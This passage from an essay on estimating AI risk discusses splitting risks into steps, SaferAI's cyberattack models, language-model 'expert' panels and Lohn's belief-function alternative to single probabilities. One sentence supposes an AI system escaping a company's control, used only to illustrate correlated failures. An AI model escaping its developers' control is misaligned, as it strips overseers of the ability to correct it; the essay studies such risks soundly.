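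Splitting a risk into parts helps because some parts have data, and people who disagree about the total can find out which part they disagree about. The method resembles Shafer and Tversky's treatment of the swimming race, where someone also has to choose the parts. That choice can change the total a lot, because small differences compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If an unsure expert tends to say 70% for any step that seems likely, three steps give 0.7³, or 34%, and six steps give 12%. An analyst could get either number from the same story by dividing it into three steps or six. The expert should give higher probabilities to smaller steps, but the fault-tree experiments suggest that people don't adjust enough when the categories change.

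The way the parts connect matters too. Suppose the experts think each of two techniques would work 40% of the time, independently of the other. The SaferAI models allow three ways to combine them:

| How the techniques are related | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker needs both | 16% |
| The attacker can try only one | 40% |
| The attacker can try both and needs one | 64% |

The same two answers can therefore give totals that differ by a factor of four, and the analyst usually decides which row applies. Analysts, rather than the experts, also decide what to leave out. In the SaferAI models, they made two sensible simplifications. They sometimes set preparatory steps to 100%, because an attacker who fails at those never launches an attack, and they didn't ask the experts about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

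Leaving out a route may be the biggest problem in estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. A chain of steps gives the probability of one route, so the total is too low if there are others. The total can also be too low when people forget to estimate each step's probability given that the earlier steps have happened. For example, if an AI system has already escaped one company's control, a second failure is probably more likely than it would have seemed beforehand, since both may have the same cause.

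Baselines are weak even for cyberattacks, which are common. Murray and colleagues explain that attackers publish little, victims often keep quiet and data on failed attempts are especially rare. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a cyber panel can draw on decades of recorded incidents, while a biosecurity panel must reason about attacks that have never occurred. A panel on AI takeover has even less evidence to draw on.

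### Panels of language models

Thousands of estimates are too many for human panels, so Murray, Quarks and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different security experts. They used these simulated experts for all nine risk models and compared them with the human panel on the ransomware attack. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, the estimated increase in total risk from AI could differ by more than a factor of ten. For example, if three quantities are each 55% lower, their product falls to 0.45³, or about an eleventh, of its original value.

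Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested such panels much more thoroughly. Five simulated experts each give an estimate and a reason, another instance of the model summarises these anonymously, and the experts then revise their estimates. Since nobody knows the true values of the quantities that interest Lorenz and Fritz, they looked for tests that any reliable estimator should pass. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a security benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the model, the predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the average of the other agents' rates would have given errors of 12 to 20 points.

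The panels also responded to evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlations on two of the three benchmarks fell from above 0.9 to below zero. The simulated experts were much worse at expressing uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

They then repeated the SaferAI pilot with simulated experts. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5.0 points and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 was close to one group of three or four people, but must have differed from Group B by an average of at least 11.6 points. The simulated experts also saw the same 25% baseline and the same puzzles in the same order as the humans, so some of the agreement could come from the form.

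Agreement would be hard to interpret even with a better human panel, because language models learn from text that experts write, so a model and a panel can make the same mistake. The benchmark predictions are a kind of seed question, and they raise the same doubt as Cooke's seeds, because predicting a score from similar scores is quite unlike predicting what criminals will do. Lorenz and Fritz accept that none of their tests can provide final proof. When they repeated a study of ice sheets and sea level in which the human panel had used Cooke's protocol, the models' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about half the humans'.

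Each step after the first in a risk model is also a conditional forecast, and AI forecasters may be particularly weak at these. They now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander reports that the models available about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute is now studying conditional forecasting with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

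An analyst can question a simulated panel twice and get independent answers, because a language model can start afresh each time. Lindley and colleagues couldn't get an independent second answer from a person. Lorenz and Fritz used this feature of simulated panels to trace one disagreement in the ransomware study to an ambiguous question. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was only about the payment, but most of the simulated experts had started from the product of the two figures. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median. An organiser could use simulated panels to find such faults before taking up any expert's time.

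The role given to the model mattered less than the choice of model. In the first round, estimates differed by an average of 2.4 points between roles on the same model and 4.8 points between models given the same role. After the summary was shared, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models hardly changed. Five experts simulated on the same model therefore provide much closer to one separate opinion than five.

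The same caution applies to asking models about catastrophe directly. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an average answer of 10.2%, with 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%. Answers from models released since March 2026 are even closer together than those from older models. If the models were all trained on the same published estimates, their answers would be close together whether or not 10% is anywhere near right.

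### A range instead of a single number

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) suggests that part of the trouble is asking for a single probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side definitely has a star and as many as four might, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. An estimate of 1/3, based on the sides you have seen, leaves out that range. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for something, and the 4/6 Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 1. The gap between them is ignorance.

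He would describe an expert's view of AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance. To get a probability, he would divide C by C + N. The three-number description uses Shafer's theory of belief functions, which allowed the expert who said 0.30 and 0.60 to assign the remaining 0.10 to neither side.

Lohn shows that the two sides in the adversarial collaboration could in theory agree about the evidence for catastrophe:

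| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

The probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but here the whole disagreement is about the strength of the evidence *against* catastrophe. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers. Lohn thinks the two groups' arguments suggest that they did disagree about the evidence for catastrophe, but the numbers would still have been worth knowing.

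The three numbers would suit an expert who has no settled probability, since she could put most of the weight on ignorance instead of inventing a midpoint. But she would have to invent two numbers instead of one. It isn't obvious that any expert starts the elicitation with a number like 0.0015 in mind, and Lohn concedes that eliciting these quantities accurately is as hard as eliciting probabilities.

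Converting and combining them also takes choices that the experts haven't made. Dividing C by C + N turns the concerned group's three numbers into 25%, but splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would turn them into about 50%. Lohn also works through two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe:

| What the rest of each expert's weight means | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
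| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty that it won't happen | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty that it won't happen | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Dempster's rule discards the conflict between the experts and rescales what is left, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of results is an important shortcoming.

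There is a good case for keeping probabilities as well. The dam owner should lower the reservoir if the chance of failure is above 5%, but can't tell from a Belief of 0.02 and a Plausibility of 0.90 whether it is. Probabilities are also easier to prove wrong. If events that someone puts at 25% happen half the time, she is badly calibrated, but a range from 0.0005 to 0.9985 is compatible with almost any record. As Murray, Quarks and colleagues say of their own uncertain figures, publishing specific numbers also lets other experts see exactly where they disagree.

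Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and add two questions, about how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. This would take little extra effort, and organisers could test whether the answers mean anything. They could ask experts for a probability of AI catastrophe in two formats, such as percentages and odds, several months apart. Experts who had reported a lot of ignorance should change their probabilities more than those who had reported little. If they didn't, the ignorance figure would probably be another number that experts produce only because they are asked for one.
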